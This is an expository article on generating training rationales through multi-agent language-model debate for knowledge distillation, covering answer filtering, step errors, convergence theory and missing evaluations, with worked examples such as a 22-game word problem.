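# Multi-agent debate as a source of training rationales, and its effect on errors in distilled student models

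## Background: training small models on written reasoning, and producing it by debate

In knowledge distillation, developers train a small language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The motive is mostly cost, since a small model is cheap to run but reasons less well without this training. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student matched the teacher's predictions. *CausalOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling causal reasoning, describes how the practice later widened, so that students now also imitate the reasoning a teacher writes down before it answers. This written reasoning is called a rationale.

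Rationales contain mistakes, and a student model trained on them learns to reproduce those mistakes. One proposed remedy is to have several models debate a question and train the student on what they write. The models first answer separately, then read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. This is meant to let one model catch false steps that another would miss. Whether the student then makes fewer false steps of its own depends on how training uses each rationale.

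### From a teacher's rationale to a student's loss

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure in two stages. The first starts from questions $x_i$ with known correct answers $y_i$. For each question the teacher writes a rationale $\hat{r}_i$ and an answer $\hat{y}_i$, and developers keep only the cases in which the teacher's answer matches the known one:

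$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, \hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i) : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

This selection is answer filtering. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to predict given example texts token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position in the retained text the student assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, given the question and everything before that position. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. *Keypoint-based Progressive Chain-of-Thought Distillation for LLMs* (2024) writes it in two parts, one for the rationale and one for the answer:

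$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,r,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x) + \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, r, x) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, $r_t$ for the rationale's token at position $t$, and $r_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The question is only context and adds no terms.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this sum smaller. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.2 to "losses" as the next word after "22 − 8 = 14". That word adds −ln 0.2, about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds about 0.11. The loss falls by the same amount whether "losses" is right or wrong, because no term in the formula depends on whether the text is true. The answer also gets no special weight. If the rationale has forty tokens and the answer has one, forty of the forty-one terms come from the rationale.

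A teacher's full probabilities hold more information than text sampled from it, but Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that the makers of proprietary models often withhold those probabilities, and that models from different families divide text into different tokens. In an alternative called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher guides it token by token. According to *CausalOPD*, this has the advantage of training the student on the kind of errors it makes itself. But it typically needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so training on teacher-written text remains common.

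### What answer filtering lets through

In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, a team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, and the task is to find how many it won. If the team won $w$ games, it lost $w - 8$, so $2w - 8 = 22$ and $w = 15$, with 7 losses. The following rationale reaches the same answer but wrongly gives 14 as the number of losses in its first step: "22 − 8 = 14 losses, half of 14 is 7, 22 − 7 = 15."

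The arithmetic and the final answer are correct, but the rationale wrongly labels 14 as the number of losses. Fourteen is the number of games left after subtracting the eight surplus wins. Those games divide evenly between wins and losses, so the team lost 7. The rationale halves 14 without giving a reason, then uses 7 as the number of losses, which contradicts its earlier label. It contains a step error, which is a false or invalid statement inside a rationale, whether or not the final answer is right. An answer filter keeps this rationale because its final answer, 15, matches the correct answer.

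Real models make the same mistake. *MetaLadder* (2025), a paper on solving problems by analogy, prints a model's solution that gives 14 losses, subtracts them from 22 and reports 8 wins. In an example from *Rainbow Padding* (2025), another model gave 14 as the number of wins. A filter discards both solutions but keeps the version that ends in 15, even though its first line is as false as the one in *MetaLadder*. A student model that learns this first line may not reproduce the halving that happens to correct it.

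In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a 4-billion-parameter model's flawed solutions with correct answers into six kinds. The most frequent kind, with 34 cases, was an operation whose preconditions the model had not checked, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 15 cases the error had no effect on the answer, and the 14 "losses" come closest to this kind. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the right expression appears without a derivation.

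Part of the explanation seems to be that a model can reach an answer without its reasoning. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no working, the correct answer was among its 64 leading candidates for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Stronger models are not immune. The team collected 32 problems on which the small model had only ever been right for bad reasons, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 4 rested on faulty reasoning; for o4-mini it was 12 of 25. (Because of how the team chose the problems, these rates say little about ordinary ones.)

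Any such count depends on what qualifies as an error. The human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) looked for missing steps and misread concepts, but they could ignore minor mistakes that didn't affect the answer. This rule gives a lower count than one that includes every false statement. For training text, every false statement should count, because the student model learns the minor mistakes too.

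Answer filtering is still widely used. The pipeline in *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) samples five solutions per problem from a teacher model and keeps those that a verifier model finds consistent with the reference answer, which left 459,600 problem–solution pairs. Some developers add a second check. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025), a separate language model checks the rationales that pass the first filter and removes those with hallucinated or spurious steps. Flawed rationales still get through when this model fails to detect the bad step.

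A student model can answer correctly even when many of its reasoning steps are wrong. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) graded the individual steps that one student wrote on medical exam questions, before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that it answered correctly both times, a judge model marked 22.1% of the steps as wrong before distillation and 37.5% after. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep all of these responses, including the wrong steps.

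Rationales with plausible steps can still harm a student model because of how they were generated. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 935 math problems in two ways: from the problem alone, and with the correct answer in the prompt plus a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the student trained on solutions written from the problem alone scored 95.1%, and the other scored 78.9%. Most of the loss came from asking the model to argue toward the answer. When the prompt included the answer without that request, the loss shrank to about a point.

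That result is relevant to debate because, from the second round on, every debater writes after reading other answers. Debate prompts do not usually tell debaters to justify those answers, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Lee and colleagues showed their model the correct answer from an answer key, while debaters read answers that may be wrong, so the experiment does not settle how rationales from debate affect a model trained on them.

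### Debate, round by round

Other models may be able to catch faulty steps that a check on the answer misses. Much of the work on this idea builds on the protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). The protocol uses several agents, which in most of the paper's experiments are copies of one language model running separately.

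In round one, each agent receives only the problem, with instructions to explain its reasoning and end with a single number in a fixed format. In round two, each agent receives the original problem and the other agents' full responses, and is asked to answer again using those responses as additional information. Any further rounds repeat round two with the latest responses. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) adopts this protocol and decides the group's final answer by majority vote on tasks with numerical answers.

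Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds on a version of GPT-3.5, and they reported that debate gave more accurate answers than a single agent or a vote without discussion. The agents were generally agreeable, but prompts that made them hold on to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Debate is not guaranteed to converge, or to converge on the correct answer, and some groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. The team also tried a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 problems.

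This is cooperative debate. Pulici, Chu and colleagues note in *MADA-RL* (2026) that it differs from the adversarial debate Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which opponents argue before a judge who picks the winner.

Three imaginary agents, A, B and C, debate the 22-game problem. In round one, A subtracts 8 from 22 and answers 14. B sets up the equation $w + (w - 8) = 22$ and answers 15. C writes the flawed rationale with 14 losses and also answers 15.

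In round two, all three agents answer 15. A reads the other two solutions, which both end in 15, and rechecks its own. Its 14 wins would leave 8 losses, a margin of 6, but the problem requires a margin of 8, so A adopts B's equation and changes its answer to 15. B keeps its solution because C agrees with it and A's earlier answer fails the same check. C's answer matches B's, so C repeats its rationale, including the incorrect count of 14 losses.

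The exchange removed a wrong answer but left C's false step in place. Another debater could have noticed it, since B's equation gives 7 losses and C's first line gives 14. But the debaters were asked for an answer to the problem, and C's answer gave them no reason to look further. One would have to count cases to know whether debaters often catch such steps anyway.

A debate can also add errors. Du and colleagues print a transcript in which two agents work out how many pieces of laundry come from 80 hotel rooms. The first correctly counts 15 pieces per room and answers 1,200. The second miscounts, gets 9 per room and answers 720. In the next round, the first agent writes that its peer had the right number per room and went wrong only in multiplying by 9 instead of 15. This is false, because the second agent's only mistake was the count per room. The second agent nevertheless endorses the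 correction and switches to 1,200. The transcript appears among the examples of debates that ended correctly, and a filter that checks only final answers would keep the false criticism.

### From transcript to training text

A debate among three agents over two rounds produces six responses, and developers have to decide which ones to train the student on. Most start by keeping only the responses with correct final answers. For *AgentArk* (2026), Luo, Jin and colleagues ran debates among five agents for up to three rounds and used a 72-billion-parameter model to check the final answers against the key. The model did not evaluate the reasoning at this stage. The resulting dataset contains about 2 million rationales for some 342,000 questions.

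First-round answers are the simplest training material. In the example, the filter keeps B's and C's answers and drops A's. The agents write first-round answers before reading one another's, so the debate has not influenced them, and they are the natural comparison for later material.

If developers use the final responses instead, all three agents contribute, so the debate enlarges the training set whether or not it removes errors. But by the last round, agents often have little left to say. In another transcript from Du and colleagues, about the hours someone must work to afford shoes and a belt, an agent's final response is one sentence of agreement with the others and a number. A student model that will later answer alone gains little from learning to agree with other agents. One method in *AgentArk* addresses this by having a strong model extract up to three distinct lines of reasoning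 from the debate record.

A corrective trace is a debate record in which an agent starts wrong and ends right after reading its peers' answers, like A's path from 14 to 15. Luo and colleagues prioritize these traces, hoping the student will learn to correct itself. However, a student trained on the whole path also learns to write, incorrectly, that the team won 14 games, unless developers exclude that part from the loss. Training on the revision alone gives the student a sound solution but leaves out the correction that produced it.

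Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overtaught, Underlearned*, sort the correct responses in a discussion more finely. A correct response is "initial" if it comes before any exchange, and "sustained" if the same agent was also right in the round before. It is "corrected" if the agent had been wrong in every earlier round, and "recovered" if the agent had been right earlier but was wrong in the round before. A's second response is therefore corrected. C's is sustained even though it contains a false step, because a response counts as correct whenever its final answer matches the key.

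The last kind of material is a pair of rationales, one right and one wrong, such as B's and A's from round one. The loss above cannot use the wrong one, so pairs need an additional objective. In *MAGDI* (2024), Chen, Saha and colleagues score both rationales and penalize the student unless the right one scores higher by a set margin. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) turns a single debate into several training records, some with reliable answers to imitate and others with misleading answers that training makes less likely. Pairs also share the filter's weakness. Pairing C's rationale with A's would train the student to follow C's, which contains the 14 losses.

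All of this assumes that developers know the right answer. Without an answer key, they can use a consensus label, which is the answer most debaters end on, but then a mistake that the debaters share becomes the training target.

### Three claims and their controls

Arguments for using debate to produce training text tend to mix three separate claims: debated rationales contain fewer step errors, student models trained on them answer more accurately, and those models make fewer step errors in their own written reasoning. Each claim needs its own comparison because none implies the next.

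The most important control for testing the first is to draw the same number of samples from the same models, with no exchange between them. Comparing the agents' last-round responses with their first-round ones would not account for the extra attempts a debate produces. Three agents over three rounds produce nine responses, which gives more to choose from than a single response. The debate responses and the independent samples should then go through the same filter and the same grading of steps.

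Ferreira and colleagues show how much this control matters, though only for answers, not for reasoning steps. They ran debates with 23 small open models and compared each debate with self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a single agent averaged 69.9%, three agents debating for three rounds reached 76.5%, and a vote over nine independent samples reached 76.8%. Without the voting result, a reader would credit the discussion with a gain of more than six points. For debates among different models, they drew the independent samples from the same models in the same proportions, so that the contribution of a strong model would not be mistaken for a benefit of debate.

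Even with an equal number of samples, debate uses more compute. In the same experiments, the two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents reread one another's responses in every round. Debate also lets each agent revise its own work, which it could do without peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) isolates this effect with a condition in which agents revise their own answers alone over several rounds. If those revisions are as free of errors as the debated ones, the exchange between agents has no added benefit.

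To test the second claim, about the student's accuracy, researchers should first compare the student with itself before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that earlier comparisons of teachers had left out this baseline. When they added it, most of the students in those math experiments turned out to have become worse. The next comparison is with a student that learns from the same teachers without a debate. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses debate in on-policy distillation, includes such a control, in which both teachers guide the student independently and with equal weight.

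Differences in the amount of training text can also confound the comparison. Debate turns some wrong answers into right ones, so more questions pass the filter. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the advantage of stronger teachers in their experiments came mainly from the larger number of correct examples, and less from better reasoning. Debate could help a student in the same way without improving the rationales themselves. This may not matter to a developer who only wants accuracy, but attributing the gain to better reasoning requires giving both students the same questions and the same number of examples.

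Accuracy cannot be used to test the third claim, because in the main experiment of Jiang and colleagues the student's answers improved while its steps got worse. In their direct test, the same student answers the same questions before and after training, and a fixed rule divides its rationales into steps. A judge model sees the question, the answer key and one step at a time, and labels the step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate is the number of wrong steps divided by the number of steps labelled either wrong or correct. Different judges gave quite different absolute rates, so Jiang and colleagues relied mainly on the change between the two measurements.

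Measuring the effect of debate requires comparing a student trained on debates with a second student trained on the same number of rationales, produced separately by the same teachers, and having the same judge check both students' steps. Comparing a student only before and after distillation mixes the effect of debate with the effect of distillation in general. For example, a student trained on debates might make more step errors than it did before distillation but fewer than the second student. Debate would then have helped, even though distillation as a whole had made the student's reasoning worse.

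## Theory: when debate removes errors and when it settles on a shared one

Debate turns some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the agents' first answers are right. If debate corrects a fraction $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $h$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

If $a = 0.7$, $c = 0.2$ and $h = 0.1$, debate corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, yet accuracy falls by one percentage point. Out of 100 answers, debate corrects 6 of the 30 that start wrong but spoils 7 of the 70 that start right.

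Debate raises accuracy only if $c/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, which is 1 when half of the first answers are right, about 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%. Agents that are already good must therefore be very hard to mislead, and debate has more to offer on hard questions. If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach $c/(c+h)$, here two thirds, from wherever it started. A group at 50% would improve and a group at 70% would get worse. (Real rates probably fall as agents come to agree, so this is only a rough guide to long debates.)

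Spoiled answers do more harm to training data when developers have no answer key, because a spoiled answer may then become the training target. Developers with a key can keep an agent's correct first response even if the agent later abandons it, so $h$ does little harm and $c$ adds examples.

### Independent and shared errors

Agents correct one another mainly where they disagree, so $c$ depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose three agents answer yes/no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on $0.7^3$ = 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are wrong on 2.7%, so when the agents all agree, they are right 34.3/(34.3 + 2.7) = 92.7% of the time.

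Now suppose all three agents hold the same false belief, which makes them all wrong on 20% of the questions. On the rest they err independently, and each is right 87.5% of the time. Each agent still scores 70%, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the shared belief.

| | Independent errors | Shared false belief on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is right | 70.0% | 70.0% |
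| Majority vote is right | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Agents are unanimous | 37.0% | 73.8% |
| Unanimous answers are right | 92.7% | 72.7% |
| Two-to-one majorities are right | 70.0% | 87.5% |

The shared belief lowers the accuracy of the majority vote by less than two points, but it lowers the accuracy of unanimous answers by twenty. Developers who keep training examples only when all the agents agree would get 370 examples from 1,000 questions if the agents' errors were independent, and 27 of those would be wrong. If the agents had the shared belief, developers would get about 738 examples, of which about 202 would be wrong. They might mistake the second dataset for the better one because it is twice as large.

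In the second case, the filter also discards the more accurate data. The agents split only on questions outside the shared belief, and there the majority is right 87.5% of the time, so keeping every majority answer would give better labels than keeping only the unanimous ones. Adding agents makes the unanimous labels less accurate, because an extra agent can break the agreement only on questions where the agents do not all share the error. With five agents, unanimous answers are right 67.2% of the time under the shared belief, compared with 98.6% if errors are independent. Almost all of the wrong examples that the filter keeps teach the same false belief, which a student model can learn more easily than scattered mistakes.

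These figures describe answers given before the agents debate. If every agent then adopted the majority answer, they would agree on every question, but even agents with independent errors would be right only 78.4% of the time. Agreement after a debate is thus weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement before it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with agents revising their answers alone for the same number of rounds, and found that debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Using different models may not prevent this, since *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a finding that language models' errors are more than 60% correlated.

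### How repeated responses outweigh the question

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) formally models how a group settles on a shared error. It assumes that an agent first infers a "latent concept", the idea behind the text it reads, and then writes a response that expresses it. In the 22-game problem, one concept might be "wins and losses add up to 22" and another might be "subtract the 8 surplus wins and stop".

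Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ a concept, $\phi_i$ the parameters of agent $i$, and $z_j^{(t)}$ the response of agent $j$ in round $t$. The probability of agent $i$'s next response is then proportional to

$$\sum_{\theta} P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(\theta \mid \phi_i) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j^{(t)} \mid \theta, \phi_i)$$

Without the final product, the expression describes how the agent would answer alone. Estornell and Liu call this product the skew caused by the other agents. Suppose an agent that has read only the question favours the right concept by 3 to 1, and that a response built on the wrong concept is twice as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one. One such response cuts the odds to 3 to 2, two cut them to 3 to 4, and five cut them to 3 to 32. The rule treats responses from five copies of one model as five separate pieces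 of evidence, even if all five made the mistake for the same reason.

Estornell and Liu show that if all agents are copies of one model, the probability that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows. They also show that as the number of responses sharing a most likely concept grows, the next response comes to depend only on that concept, and no longer on the minority's arguments or the question.

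The last result concerns misconceptions. A model has a misconception about a true concept $\theta^*$ if some false concept $\theta'$ seems to it the better explanation for more than half of the problems that $\theta^*$ generates:

$$P_{x \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\,P(x \mid \theta', \phi) > P(x \mid \theta^*, \phi)\,\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $m$ of the $n$ agents share a misconception, the expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as $m$ rises. Estornell and Liu add that using more models is unlikely to help, because models learn from much the same data.

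The first two results are limits for very large groups and do not give the size of the effect for three or five agents. The result on misconceptions compares groups with more or fewer misled members, not debate with a vote, so it doesn't show that debate makes a misled group worse than it was. Estornell and Liu's experiments do support the general direction. Models shown eleven responses were more likely to give a particular answer the more often it appeared among them. But six copies of GPT-3.5 improved from 53% to 88% on arithmetic through debate, so that debate does not look static. Part of the gain may come from pooling alone, since right sums match while wrong ones tend to differ from one another.

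Their proposed remedy includes "diversity pruning", in which each agent sees only the responses that differ most. They prove that when at least half of the agents share a misconception, pruning lowers the chance that the debate converges on it. Nobody can observe concepts directly, so in practice they compare numerical representations of the text, and they acknowledge that this works poorly for arithmetic.

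Their model also leaves little room for checking, because once an agent has settled on a concept, the question and the other responses no longer affect what it writes. The agent can switch to another method, but it has no separate way to spot a mistaken step in a solution whose method is sound.

### Why expected belief stays flat

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which agents see only one another's answers. Each agent holds a count $\alpha^{(k)}$ for every possible answer $k$. To respond, it draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are these counts, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Overall, its probability of giving answer $k$ is that answer's share of its total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, itself included.

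Let answer 1 be correct, let $S$ be an agent's total count, and let $p = \alpha^{(1)}/S$ be its belief in the correct answer. Suppose the agent reads $N$ answers and the agents behind them have an average belief of $p$ as well. On average, $Np$ of those answers are right, so the agent's expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{pS + Np}{S + N} = p$$

For example, an agent with 7 of its 10 counts on the correct answer has a belief of 70%. If it reads three answers, 2.1 of them are right on average, so its expected belief is 9.1/13, which is still 70%. Its belief does change in any single debate. Three right answers raise it to 10/13, or 77%, and three wrong ones lower it to 7/13, or 54%. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. In the balance above, corrections and spoiled answers cancel out, so $(1-a)c = ah$.

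A vote can still help. Three such agents voting on their first answers are right 78.4% of the time, as in the earlier example. In this model, one round of debate before the vote lowers this to 78.0%. The agents' average belief stays the same, but all three have updated on the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

Choi and colleagues prove that with enough agents, a vote is almost certain to be right, provided that the correct answer is the one agents are most likely to give. When agents share a misconception, a wrong answer can become the most likely one, and adding votes then makes it more certain to win. With four options and a 20-point lead for the correct one, the main guarantee applies only above 100 agents, but a second guarantee covers small groups whose members are right more than half the time.

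To test the martingale result, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds of debate. With copies of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at 80% on professional medicine but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on GSM8K. Choi and colleagues describe the curves as essentially flat, but on the last two tasks the agents seem to have spoiled more answers than they corrected, which is worse than the theory predicts.

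In another experiment, Choi and colleagues prevented spoiling by locking in each agent's answer once it was correct, which sets $h$ to zero. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. They note that this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer. But developers who produce training data with an answer key can keep correct responses from any round and avoid most of the loss that the theory describes.

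The result requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. With different models, individual beliefs can drift. For example, if two agents have equal total counts of 10 and beliefs of 90% and 50%, their expected beliefs after one round are about 87% and 53%. The average remains at 70%. If the agent at 90% had a larger total count, it would be harder to sway, and the average would rise.

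Something like this averaging happens in practice. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. A pair that always settled on the right verdict when either member had it would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member. But when the agents sought consensus, the result was close to the average of the two, and strong agents gave up correct judgments to agree with weak ones. The paper also proves that an ideal judge never benefits when the search for consensus removes disagreements from the transcript. So mixed groups have more errors they could correct, but they lose much of that advantage when the procedure rewards agreement.

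The biggest omission in the model of Choi and colleagues is argument, since a careful proof and a bare guess each add one count. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's own critique of what it has read, and shows that if this critique favors the correct answer, expected belief in that answer rises. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that debates among some models move outside the range of the initial opinions, which simple averaging cannot produce. Agents therefore seem to do more than count opinions, though the effect is not always good.

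Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) start from other assumptions and reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), they prove that a debate with a correct initial seed converges to the truth. If all the agents share an error, there may be no such seed.

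### Adding confidence and initial diversity

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model but change two of its assumptions to obtain a gain. First, agents attach a confidence $w$ to each answer, and an answer adds $w$ to the count instead of one. Zhu and colleagues assume that confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right, so that right answers receive a larger share of the total confidence than their share of the answers:

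$$\frac{E[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{right})\,]}{E[\,w\,]} \geq p$$

Expected belief in the correct answer then rises over the rounds, which makes the belief a submartingale. If the three agents with 7 of 10 counts on the correct answer report a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.5 when wrong, their expected belief after one round is 71.9% instead of 70%. Swapping the two confidence levels lowers it to 68.0%.

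The proof has a gap because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. The claim can fail if confidence varies widely for right answers and is only slightly higher on average than for wrong ones. The problem is minor when confidence is clearly higher for right answers.

A more serious problem is that the assumption must hold for the question under debate. Agents that share a misconception may be confidently wrong about that question even if their confidence is well calibrated across a whole test, and weighting by confidence then strengthens the error.

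Ordinary models barely meet the assumption even on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean that confidence was uninformative. Zhu and colleagues raised this to 75% with reinforcement learning, and also trained the agents to use one another's confidence. Debate among the trained agents beat a majority vote by 0.2 to 3.9 points on eight test sets. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, because it also rewarded correct answers.

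The other change is to start with more varied answers. Zhu and colleagues sample ten answers and select five that include as many distinct ones as possible. They prove that this raises the chance of success, but they assume most of that result, namely that success becomes no less likely as the number of distinct answers grows.

Whether it holds may depend on how hard the question is. Suppose one of the ten sampled answers is right, six repeat the same mistake and the other three are each a different mistake. Selecting five distinct answers raises the share of right ones from 10% to 20%. If instead seven are right and three are different mistakes, there are only four distinct answers, so the five selected include two right ones and the share falls from 70% to 40%. The right answer is still the most common, but its lead is much smaller, and under the counting rule the agents' belief in it would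 tend to fall.

The measured effects are mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the selection raised the chance that at least one of the five starting answers was correct, from 79% to 91%. Accuracy after debate was higher than accuracy after a vote on GSM8K (92.0% against 90.8%), but lower on the full MMLU test (74.3% against 76.4%). Diversity also cannot help when all ten samples contain the same error.

### From answers to reasoning steps

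None of these results concerns the steps of a rationale. In the counting model, a response consists only of its answer. In the 22-game example, agents B and C both answered 15, so their responses count as identical, even though C's contains a false step. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the martingale result requires a fixed list of possible answers and a counting rule, and that open-ended text meets neither condition. Rationales are open-ended text, so debate could improve them while accuracy stays flat, or make them worse while accuracy rises.

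Estornell and Liu's model covers whole responses, but they define success by the final answer. Their reasoning could also apply to individual steps. If several agents use the same invalid shortcut, each repetition would make the other agents more likely to use it, whether or not it leads to the right answer.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) argues that if each round of a debate depends only on the previous round's text, information about the original evidence can be lost but never regained. In one of Shin's experiments on checking claims against evidence, debate kept 88% of the original accuracy, while a score for how well the evidence supported the responses fell by 43%.

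The theory applies only when agents no longer see the evidence. In the protocol of Du and colleagues, agents receive the original problem again in every round, and for a math problem that is all the evidence. Shin's score also measures support from a supplied text, not the validity of a deduction. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can hold up fairly well while the reasoning deteriorates.

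Many debaters seem to settle on an answer before they begin to argue for it, which is another reason to doubt that better answers come with better reasoning steps. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer matched the agent's eventual one in 65% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22% when agents revised alone. Arguing for an answer already chosen resembles the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which reasoning toward a given answer produced worse training data.

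Zhu and colleagues print a debate in which an agent reaches the correct answer with faulty reasoning. The question is which phase the Moon must be in if it sets at noon, and the correct answer is third quarter. The agent first answers "full" with a confidence of 3 out of 10, then reads four other responses and switches to third quarter with a confidence of 8. Only one of the four gives the correct answer, so the agent may have responded to the argument rather than to a count of answers. But its new rationale also endorses another agent's false claim that the Moon must be fully illuminated when it sets at noon, and adds that a full moon remains possible. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this response, and developers looking for traces in which an agent corrects itself would value it highly.

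## Checks on the rationales: whether debate and peer review leave fewer wrong steps

Testing whether debate leaves fewer wrong steps requires grading the steps, which researchers rarely do. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations of debate check only whether the final answer is correct. This is true of the best-known experiments, with one partial exception.

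### Answers and facts in the first debate experiments

In 2023, Du and colleagues compared debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with three simpler methods. These are the results for arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and biographies, in percent:

| | Single agent | Agent revises its own answer | Vote without discussion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
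| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |

The first two rows count only final answers. An arithmetic problem was a sum such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, and a response with the right total scored a point regardless of its working. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four problems out of 100, which is well within the margin of error. The lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is stronger evidence for debate, although each debate produced six responses and the vote apparently used three.

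The biographies are the exception because they are scored on their statements. The agents wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists, and ChatGPT judged whether each agreed with a list of facts from Wikipedia, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Du and colleagues ignored the "uncertain" verdicts and acknowledge that a false statement about something not on the list does not lower the score. Omissions may also raise the score, since dropping a doubtful date probably turns a "no" into an "uncertain". The agents tended to leave out facts on which they disagreed. This still improves the text for training, because a student cannot learn a false sentence that has been removed. But facts that all the agents gave were very hard to change, so a shared false belief would probably remain.

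Some transcripts show debate correcting the reasoning itself. In the small trial that paired ChatGPT with Bard, Bard alone solved 11 of 20 problems, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two together 17. One problem asks how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute if it breaks off at 40%, waits 20 minutes for a restart and begins again from zero. ChatGPT counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard left out the time already spent and took 40% of 200 to be 40. Both answers were wrong, but Bard had correctly noted in passing that the whole file takes 100 minutes. In round two, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the interrupted download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download to get 160, with no arithmetic errors.

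Another transcript shows why a raw count of errors can mislead. An agent counting the gems in a treasure chest first answers 225, then 560, making a false step each time. In its third response, it agrees with its peer's answer of 595 in two sentences, without showing any working. Because that response has almost no steps, it adds no errors to the count. Any count has to account for the length of the reasoning, or debate will look better simply because agents stop showing their working.

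### A missing comparison

No published study seems to have graded the individual steps of debate-written rationales against those of an equal number of independent rationales from the same models, using either human annotators or a process reward model (a model trained to score each reasoning step). Several studies have done related work. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 to rate debaters' reasoning on logic puzzles from 1 to 4, to see whether agents follow the better-argued opinions. Keramati and colleagues also use a judge model to score debaters' reasoning, but they compare the debater who proposes with the one who criticizes, not debate with a single model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examines 100 failed debates and attributes 65 of them to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions, but a sample of failures cannot show how often debate adds or removes errors overall.

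Luo and colleagues graded their student models' reasoning but not the reasoning in the debates. They trained a process reward model on debate data to prefer steps that agree with the debaters' consensus, so using it to grade the debates would be circular.

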